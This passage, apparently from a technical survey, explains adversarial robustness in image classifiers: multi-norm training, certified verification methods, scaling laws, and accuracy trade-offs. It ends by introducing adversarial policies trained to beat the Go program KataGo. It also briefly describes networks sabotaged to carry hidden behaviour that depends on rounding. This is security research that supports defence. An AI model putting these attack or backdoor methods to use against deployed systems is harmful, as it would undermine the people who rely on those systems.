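| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

Max training recovers most of the accuracy that the single-type networks lose, and on CIFAR-10 it ends about five points below the ceiling. Gradient masking again explains part of the large shortfall in the first row. The network learned threshold filters to resist ℓ∞ attacks, and these filters kept the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training from finding its weaknesses. Its accuracy was 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. So even training on strong PGD attacks can cause gradient masking.

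### Why robustness to one change can cost robustness to another

Some of the gap may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong input and thousands of weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker can reverse only the weak inputs. An ℓ1 attacker limited to a total change of 2 can flip the strong input but can't reverse all the weak ones. If there are 10,000 weak inputs and each must move by 0.06, reversing them all would take a total change of 600.

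When the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak inputs of an example labelled +1, the strong input points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The inputs look exactly the same when the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong input of an example labelled −1. Because the two kinds of attacked example have different labels, a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%, so on average it does no better than guessing.

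Rotations and shifts conflict with ℓ∞ noise in a similar way, because they can move the strong input to a position the classifier doesn't rely on. In one setting with 49 possible positions, separate classifiers can each exceed 90% accuracy against one of the two attacks, but no single classifier can average more than about 57.5% across both.

Tramèr and Boneh stress that such tasks are much simpler than real data. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that the conflict exists there too but is much milder, and a better training method might reduce it. The max-trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so a good part of the problem was carrying robustness over to new images.

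A later method trains a second network to generate perturbations that help against several norms at once. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it reached 51.1% accuracy under the unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.4% for the best network trained in a single norm. The improvement is probably smaller, because elsewhere they list single-norm networks of what seems to be the same design at 41.5% and 45.8%. Measured against the higher figure, the gain would be about five points.

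### When "outside the threat model" is a good answer

A defender can reply that a threat model specifies which perturbations a network should resist. Mądry and colleagues defined the allowed perturbations before training and claimed robustness only to those. Tramèr and Boneh accept this defence of the MNIST network. They write that it is "somewhat unfair" to call the network's ℓ2 failure overfitting, because the network does what its designers trained it to do.

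The reply is adequate when the original claim named a norm and a budget and the successful attack lies outside them. For example, Durgule's 8.35% at ε = 0.2 doesn't contradict the 72.98% at ε = 0.1. The reply is also adequate when the limits exclude something the attacker actually can't do. A threat model for malicious PDF files, for instance, can leave out the removal of keywords with little loss.

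A universal perturbation within the training budget is inside the specification, so a model's failure on it can't be excused by saying that the attacker left the set of perturbations used in training. The MNIST results also show that testing with ℓ2 PGD alone is not enough to support a claim of ℓ2 robustness.

The reply that an attack exceeds the ℓ∞ limit is weakest for a system in use, where attackers don't have to stay within any norm limit. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. If the new ads get through, the blocker has failed, even if the changes exceed the limit.

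Training on several kinds of perturbation does not fully protect a network against mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on both ℓ∞ noise and rotations, then let the attacker combine the two, splitting the perturbation budget between them. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of mixture lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise did less damage, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. In a linear model, the effects of two kinds of noise add up, so splitting the budget between them does no more harm than using it all on the more harmful one. A rotation moves the pixels instead of adding to them, and the attacker can then choose noise that exploits the new arrangement.

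## Why is surviving every known attack not a guarantee?

A network can fail even against perturbations of the kind and size used in its training, because an image that survives every known attack may still have an adversarial example that nobody has found. Suppose researchers test a network on 100 images. Attacks succeed on 25 of them, and a proof rules out every allowed perturbation for 60. The other 15 images are undecided, so true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 60% and 75%:

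$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

A better attack can lower the upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and a better method of proof can raise the lower bound. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that even AutoAttack's result is only an upper bound.

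An undecided image may still be robust. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but only against tiny perturbations if the images lie close to the decision boundary.

### What a perfect inner search would prove

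Adversarial training would guarantee robustness on a training image if its inner maximisation found the highest loss exactly and that loss ended up below 0.69, which ensures a correct label. PGD can miss the highest loss, so an image may appear safe during training but still be vulnerable.

Even an exact search for attacks during training would not guarantee robustness on new images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues resisted PGD far better on its training images than on test images. A better search during training might not have helped much, since PGD was already finding the failures on test images. A guarantee for a new image requires checking the finished network on that image.

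Even then, the check proves only that the label stays the same within the budget. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that confidently misclassifies a cat as a dog can get a valid certificate for "dog". Certified accuracy therefore counts only test images whose label is both stable and correct.

### Why checking is hard

The difficulty comes largely from the network's ReLUs, each of which is off for negative inputs and on for positive ones. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find the worst allowed perturbation exactly. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ possible combinations of states, which is already 1,024 for ten ReLUs.

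Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They did it by turning a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate this clause:

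$$1-\max\big(0,\; 1-(A+B+(1-C))\big)$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, so with 50 clauses its output can reach 50 only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. Further ReLUs rule out values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. A program that quickly answered such questions for every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

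This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs with two cases each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, the program puts off splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as it can. The program proved several properties, including that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

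### Bounding one neuron

Many ReLUs can't change state within the budget at all, and simple arithmetic often shows it. Take a neuron that reads two pixel values and computes

$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2, \qquad h=\max(s,0)$$

Suppose the pixel values are 0.5 and 0.4, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest possible s is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.7, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.3. The attacker can therefore switch the ReLU on or off, and its output h lies between 0 and 0.3.

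If the neuron also added a constant of 1, s would range from 0.3 to 1.3 and the ReLU would always be on, so there would be only one state to check. The same is true with a constant of −0.5, because s would range from −1.2 to −0.2 and the ReLU would always be off.

Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer, using each layer's output ranges as the next layer's input ranges, until every logit has a range. If the "cat" logit lies between 3 and 5 and no other logit can exceed 2.5, the network provably outputs "cat" for every allowed perturbation.

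The ranges are valid but often much too wide. Suppose the network contains two copies of the neuron above, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.3 to 0.3 because it ignores that both copies read the same pixels. This error grows with depth, so when the ranges at the end overlap, an adversarial example may or may not exist.

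### Exact verification, and what PGD missed

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used such bounds to make exact verification faster. They turned the whole network into a list of linear constraints, with an on-off switch a for each ReLU that could change state. If s lies between l and u, the constraints are

$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge s,\quad h\le ua,\quad h\le s-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}$$

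With a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal s. A solver then looks for an allowed image on which some wrong logit exceeds the correct one. Any such image is an adversarial example. If the solver shows that the constraints can't all hold, that proves no allowed image is adversarial.

For several small MNIST networks, the solver settled all 10,000 test images, so true robust accuracy is known exactly. Tjeng and colleagues report error rates, which the table converts to accuracies:

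| Training and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| For certification, 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| For certification, 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| For certification, 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| For certification, 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% |

At a budget of 0.4, about one in six images that survived PGD had an adversarial example. PGD was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example was only just within the budget. These results use a single attack that predates AutoAttack, and a modern ensemble would probably have found some of the examples it missed. Only the first row is for an adversarially trained network, and PGD was off by less than a percentage point there.

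The time needed to verify an image depends heavily on how the network was trained. Two networks of the same design each had 4,804 ReLUs. In the one trained for certification, an average of 121 ReLUs could change state at a perturbation budget of 0.1, and verifying an image took 3.5 seconds. In the adversarially trained one, 546 could change state, and verifying an image took 136 seconds on average. The solver timed out on some images after 20 minutes, so the network's true robust accuracy is known only to lie between 92.79% and 95.79%.

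Exact methods also worked on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained for certification at 8/255. The solver left 0.31% of images undecided and placed true robust accuracy between 22.40% and 22.71%, compared with 23.48% under PGD.

Current verifiers first compute bounds for the whole network. If these are inconclusive, they split an undecided ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases and bound each case separately, repeating as needed. Extra time helps less than one might hope. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, and their comparison of the best networks did not change.

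### Training for certification

Whereas adversarial training lowers a lower bound on the worst-case loss, certified training lowers an upper bound:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\mathrm{PGD}},\,y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\le\;L_{\mathrm{bound}}$$

With interval bounds, the method computes the loss from the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logit for every other class. If the correct class is "cat" and the logits range from 3 to 5 for "cat", 1 to 2.5 for "dog" and 0 to 1.5 for "frog", the method uses 3, 2.5 and 1.5, which gives a loss of 0.60. Perhaps no allowed image produces those three logits together, so training may reduce the network's accuracy to protect it against an impossible attack.

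One would expect tighter bounds to train better networks, but the crude intervals work best. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that blames the tighter bounds for making the training objective discontinuous and hard to optimise. Most recent methods mix the two kinds of training, with a weight α:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{bound}}$$

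This mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes from running a verifier on the trained network.

Melis and colleagues replaced the PGD part with a "teacher", an adversarially trained network of the same design whose predictions the new network learns to match on attacked images. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

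| Network and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | None of 10 images |
| New network, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | None of 10 images |
| New network, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, the new network's true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. The teacher's could be anywhere up to 41.99%, so the teacher may well be more robust, but nobody can show it. Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier failed on the first ten images it tried. Ten failures are compatible with a true certified accuracy as high as 26%, although the verifier failed on the first ten images for all five of their teachers.

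Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Plain interval training, the oldest of these methods, reaches 35.28% when well tuned, about half a point less than the newest. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose training settings using the test images. When Kaulen's team used separate images instead, the results were always worse. This doesn't affect a proof about a particular image, but the published percentages overstate how many new images a verifier could certify.

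### Limiting how fast the outputs can change

Some networks need no verifier because their design limits how much any perturbation can change the outputs. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never change by more than L times the change in the input. With L = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation of size ε can lower the correct logit by at most ε and raise another by at most ε, so the label cannot change if the correct logit leads every other by more than 2ε. For ε = 8/255, the lead must exceed 16/255, or about 0.063.

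Brau and colleagues give the general rule, in which m is the lead:

$$R_\infty=\frac{m}{2L}, \qquad R_2=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The lead is available as soon as the network has classified the image, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Finding a useful L is harder. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid value, but ten layers with a constant of 2 give 1,024, which shrinks every certificate about a thousandfold. Designers therefore build each layer with a constant of at most 1 and train the network to produce large leads.

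At 8/255, these designs do better than interval methods. SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), reached 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding ten million artificial images to the training set and dropping one regularisation technique raised this to 41.78%.

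### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any base network, because it only needs the network's labels. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The certificate is a radius in the ℓ2 norm:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{lower}})$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_lower is a cautious estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, it converts 50% to 0, 90% to 1.28 and 99% to 2.33.

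The formula comes from the case of a straight boundary at a distance r from the image. Noise carries a copy across the boundary only if it moves the copy more than r toward it, so the share of copies that keep the label is Φ(r/σ). Solving for r gives the formula. A straight boundary is the worst case, so the radius is valid for boundaries of any shape.

Jung and Szyller used σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, with 100 noisy copies to pick the label and 10,000 to estimate its probability. A p_lower of 0.9 then gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58. If p_lower is below 0.5, the classifier returns no label. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, p_lower is only about 0.9993 and the radius about 0.80. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows every colour value to shift by 8/255, a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so no certificate at these settings can cover the whole budget. Noisier copies would allow a larger radius,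 but they are harder to classify.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the base network, which may be as fragile as before. It is also statistical. At these settings, each estimate has up to a 0.1% chance of being too high, so around ten certificates in 10,000 could be unjustified.

### A narrow gap on MNIST and a wide one on CIFAR-10

The accuracy a verifier can prove is sometimes close to the accuracy measured under attack. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an MNIST network that Huan Zhang and colleagues had trained for certification at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 93.96%, and a verifier had already proved at least 93.32%. This leaves at most 64 of the 10,000 test images that AutoAttack failed to break and the verifier failed to certify. Zhang and colleagues had reported 96.38% under their own attack, so AutoAttack did lower the measured accuracy, but no future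 attack within this budget can lower it below 93.32%.

This certified network was also the most resistant to attack of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, ahead of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which scored 88.50%.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best attacked and certified figures are far apart and belong to different networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
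|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of the RobustBench ranking | 93.68% | 73.71% | Not reported |
| SortNet with artificial images | 54.75% | Not reported | 41.78% |

The RobustBench figure is from April 2026. The certified record is older but seems to stand. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this budget, and the June 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues lists nothing above SortNet's original 40.39%.

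The 41.78% and 73.71% figures come from different networks, so the 32-point gap between them isn't a range for either network's true robust accuracy. SortNet's true robust accuracy is between 41.78% and its clean accuracy of 54.75%. The RobustBench leader's is at most 73.71%, with no useful lower bound.

Larger networks haven't closed the gap. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks with up to billions of parameters, certified in the ℓ2 norm. With extra training data, making these networks even larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

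### Which is worth more?

The case for certificates is that they end the cycle of defence and attack for the perturbations they cover, whereas accuracy measured under known attacks can always fall when a stronger attack is found. MeanSparse, a 2024 defence, adds a processing step to the network that leads the RobustBench ranking. The modified network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would make it the most robust on the list, and *VanillaBench* still reported that figure in July 2026. An attack that used BPDA to get a usable gradient through the added step lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the step.

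However, a certificate covers only the stated set of perturbations. A proof for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 doesn't cover a rotation or a perturbation of 9/255. The proof also usually assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round their calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes MNIST networks with hidden behaviour that depends on rounding. One was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit, and leading verifiers failed to account for every way such networks could run. Someone had to sabotage the networks to produce this behaviour, so the result matters most when a network comes from an untrusted source.

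SortNet also loses clean accuracy, and mislabels 45% of CIFAR-10 images with no attacker present. The adversarially trained network that leads RobustBench has an accuracy under attack 19 points higher than SortNet's clean accuracy, so its true robust accuracy would have to be overestimated by 19 points to be only that high. AutoAttack has exposed larger overestimates in designers' own tests, but Xie and colleagues' 17 combined attacks lowered the AutoAttack results of leading networks by less than a point. The RobustBench leader is therefore very probably more robust than SortNet at this budget, although only SortNet's robustness has been proved.

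## How far can adversarial training go, and what does it cost?

The leading network on RobustBench, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, is the result of six years of improvements to adversarial training. These are the main steps in the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255, as listed by RobustBench:

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
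| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A modified network design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first two networks have the same design, so most of that nine-point gain probably came from the training method. After that, data mattered most. The 2020 record holder scored 65.87% with extra images, but the same design scored 57.14% without them. A smaller network with the extra images scored 62.76%. A much smaller network trained on 100 million generated images scored 58.50%, which still beat the large network without extra images.

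The best listed network trained without additional images of any kind reaches 58.09%, only five points above TRADES, which came out five years earlier.

The generated images come from systems such as diffusion models. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues measured how much these images help a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% when it trained on only the original CIFAR-10 images and 73.77% when nine-tenths of the training images were generated.

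Theory suggests that robust networks need more data. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that, in a simple artificial task, the number of examples needed for robustness, relative to ordinary learning, grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that square root is about 55. The proof doesn't cover real images, but it fits the robust overfitting described earlier, in which networks resist attacks on their training images far better than on new ones.

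### The current record

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the 2024 network first in June 2026. With the paper's own defence added, that network scored 76.4%, but this is not comparable with the record because the test used only a quarter of the test images and a different set of attacks. The defence also masks gradients, because it compares each image with class averages that depend partly on the other images in the same batch.

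Wu and colleagues' largest transformer reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy. This seems to be the best comparable published result, but it isn't on RobustBench's list, where the record is 73.71%.

Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100. The best result in RobustBench's ranking for that dataset is 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%.

### A scaling law for robustness

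The 73.71% network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether more computing power would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings and ranged in quality from poor to nearly realistic.

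They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With N weights, D training images and perfect image quality, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term stays the same regardless of the size of either. For imperfect images, the last term is larger and the second is somewhat smaller, so adding more of them reduces the loss by less. The formula also predicted the losses well for two generators that weren't used to fit it.

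A second fit converts the loss to accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

With 100 million weights and 100 million perfect images, the loss is 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.48 = 0.70, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%. With unlimited weights and images, the loss is 0.48 and the accuracy is about 90%. These accuracies are for 40-step PGD, and are about a percentage point higher than they would be under AutoAttack.

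The exponents are small, so getting closer to that ceiling takes far more computation. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second about 20 times as many images. Computation grows with the product of the two, so halving the remaining distance to the ceiling takes more than 350 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

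The formula was useful for planning at ordinary scales. According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training data. With the same training computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with the previous record holder's 70.69%. For the new record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million samples. They drew the samples from 300 million different generated images and mixed in one real image for every seven generated ones.

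The predicted plateau is much less certain. The record run took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate for human performance extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion. Another formula that fits the data well has a final term of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. With images from one of the best generators used, instead of perfect ones, the ceiling would be about 84%. All the fits assume the same training method and the same family of networks, and a better method could change the constants.

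### When the attack changes what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether people could still recognise the attacked images. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled those attacked images and said how confident they were. The three people later labelled the original versions.

On average, the people chose the correct label for about 64% of the attacked images. Assuming they would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this figure.

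A stricter count gives a lower figure. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most raters saw the same wrong class as the network, such as a dog where the original showed a horse. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

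The people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original versions of the 2,629 images, so some of their errors on the attacked versions are due to the photographs being small and blurry, not to the attack.

If a perturbation changes an image's correct label, the resulting image is invalid and isn't an adversarial example. The usual budget of 8/255 is large enough to do this to some CIFAR-10 images, so a score of 100% would be a sign that something was wrong. This was easy to miss when networks were weaker, because an attacker could fool them with changes that meant nothing to people. Fooling a robust network often requires changing features that people also use.

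Removing the 727 images raises the record network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. But the raters saw only images on which this network had failed, so removing any of them would raise its score. Some of the attacked images it classified correctly may also be invalid. An attack on another network would produce different images, so one list of exclusions can't correct the whole leaderboard.

The 90.46% also doesn't measure human robustness, because the images were chosen to fool the network rather than the people rating them. An attacker who could optimise against a person's own responses might do much better. The close match between the predicted plateau and the human result is therefore less meaningful than it looks. The human figure is also a rough estimate, since it comes from only three raters, all from the research team.

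### Do networks accept too many images?

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why robustness has been so hard to achieve. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. If the manifold for "cat" fills almost the whole space of possible images, a picture of a dog is bound to be close to an image that the network labels "cat".

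To sample the set, they start from random noise and change the pixels to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 90%. They repeat this from many random starts, then estimate in how many directions the resulting images vary. One measure is the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here λⱼ is the variance of the images along direction j. This is the same calculation that Mehouachi and Jabari used to count the pixels that contribute to a gradient, applied to directions instead of pixels.

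The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically about 3.5% farther away than the first, but in 500 dimensions it is only 0.14% farther.

These are the approximate results for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values:

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Neighbour-based estimate |
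|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | 10 | 20 |
| One class, most robust networks | 250 | 150 |
| One class, ordinary network | 3,060 | at least 500 |

The pattern also holds for larger images. The sets for an ordinary ImageNet network had more than 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, the set for a meaningless string of letters was about as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

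Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class sets with fewer dimensions that lay farther from random noise. Most images sampled from these sets looked like noise to people. The recognisable ones came from the most robust networks, in the classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and its sets for those classes had participation ratios of 80 to 140.

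Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the large number of dimensions causes adversarial examples. They support this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimensions increase from a few to 3,072, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. But a budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3, so the model doesn't explain why attacks succeed within that budget.

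A high participation ratio may also be a result of fragility rather than a measure of its cause. The search starts from random noise, which has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network is easy to fool, the search has to change the noise only slightly before the probability passes 90%, so the final images still vary in almost every direction. For a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more, and the images become more alike.

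Salvatore and colleagues partly address this by repeating the distance measurement from natural images, with similar results, but that doesn't test the dimension estimates. The 90% threshold is also a problem because robust networks usually give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60–70%, so the samples are unusually confident cases for robust networks but normal ones for ordinary networks.

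Strictly speaking, the set of images above the threshold has full dimension for every network. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so any image above the threshold can move slightly in all 3,072 directions and stay above it. The dimension estimates therefore describe how widely the samples spread. To test directly whether a smaller spread makes a network more robust, researchers could train a network to reduce it. The 18 networks had not been trained for this purpose, and adversarial training could have produced both the robustness and the smaller spread.

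### The cost in computation

Adversarial training is expensive because the attack has to run at every training step. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the cost in forward passes through the network:

| Part of one training step | Ordinary training | TRADES with 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Running the attack | 0 | 21 |
| Computing the loss and updating the weights | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

Each step thus takes nine times as much computation, and the best networks also need far more images. The record network only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, but by Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, training it took about a thirtieth of the computation they estimate for Llama 7B, a general-purpose language model.

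Developers can reduce the computation needed to run the network later by making it smaller and training it for longer. A network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more training computation for the same predicted loss.

Adversarial training may require relatively less computation for larger models in other fields. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the computation needed to reduce an attack's success rate below 10% on text classifiers that detect spam. This computation grew roughly as the 0.6th power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Its original training needed ten times as much, so the defence took a smaller share of the total.

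### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report what an ordinary network would have scored. *VanillaBench* made this comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy they lacked on average:

| Dataset and budget | Compared with the best ordinary network | Compared with the same or a similar design | Exactly the same design only |
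|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first column overstates how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. The ImageNet figure of 8.5 points is probably the most reliable, since every network there was matched with an ordinary one of the same design and nearly all trained without extra data. The CIFAR-10 averages include some unusual entries, such as a network trained for certification that has only 44.73% clean accuracy.

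Adversarial training now reduces accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images less than it used to. The ten most robust networks score on average 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary network, which reaches 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, the gap is still 21.2 points.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier can't become robust without losing clean accuracy in their artificial task, where most of the useful information is in features that an attacker can reverse. More training data can't remove that conflict. But the proof doesn't show how much of the information in real photographs is in such features.

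In 2022, Pang and colleagues claimed that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. On RobustBench, their large network has 89.01% clean accuracy and 63.35% robust accuracy. An earlier network of the same design, also trained with a million generated images, has 88.54% and 64.20%, so the gain in clean accuracy still came with a small loss of robustness.

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence that much of the loss in clean accuracy can be avoided. In their experiment with generated images, clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%, and robust accuracy also rose. A larger network and longer training then improved both further. When they doubled the weight that TRADES puts on robustness from 3 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell from 71.31% to 70.69%. In the original TRADES experiments, a higher weight had raised robust accuracy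 by several points.

Much of the accuracy that older networks lost on clean images therefore seems to have been due to too little data and training. The gap may still not close completely. Even Wu and colleagues' best network misclassifies 4.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network.

The invalid images suggest that some of the conflict is real at this budget. Suppose an attacker can make an image of a horse look like a dog to people without exceeding 8/255. A network that still labels it "horse" counts as robust, but it would also have to mislabel a real photograph of a dog that looked the same. A smaller budget would make such cases rarer.

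Another approach, a 2024 method called MixedNUTS, mixes the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate one. On RobustBench, its clean accuracy is 95.19%, 1.5 points above the leaderboard's top network, and its robust accuracy is 69.71%, 4 points below.

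## Does the same pattern hold outside image classification?

An image classifier trained against PGD also resists other attacks with the same size limit, because they all search the same set of slightly changed images. An opponent in a board game or someone typing a request to a chatbot isn't limited to small changes, and finding a good attack can take far more work than it does for images.

### Go: an opponent that learns a strategy

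KataGo, the strongest openly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and "visits" measure how much it searches per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to beat KataGo.

The adversary can only make legal moves, so the attack has no perturbation or perturbation budget. It plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it plans ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires the network's outputs but not its weights or gradients. The attack learns one strategy that works in many games, which makes it a little like a universal perturbation, whereas PGD computes a new perturbation for each image.

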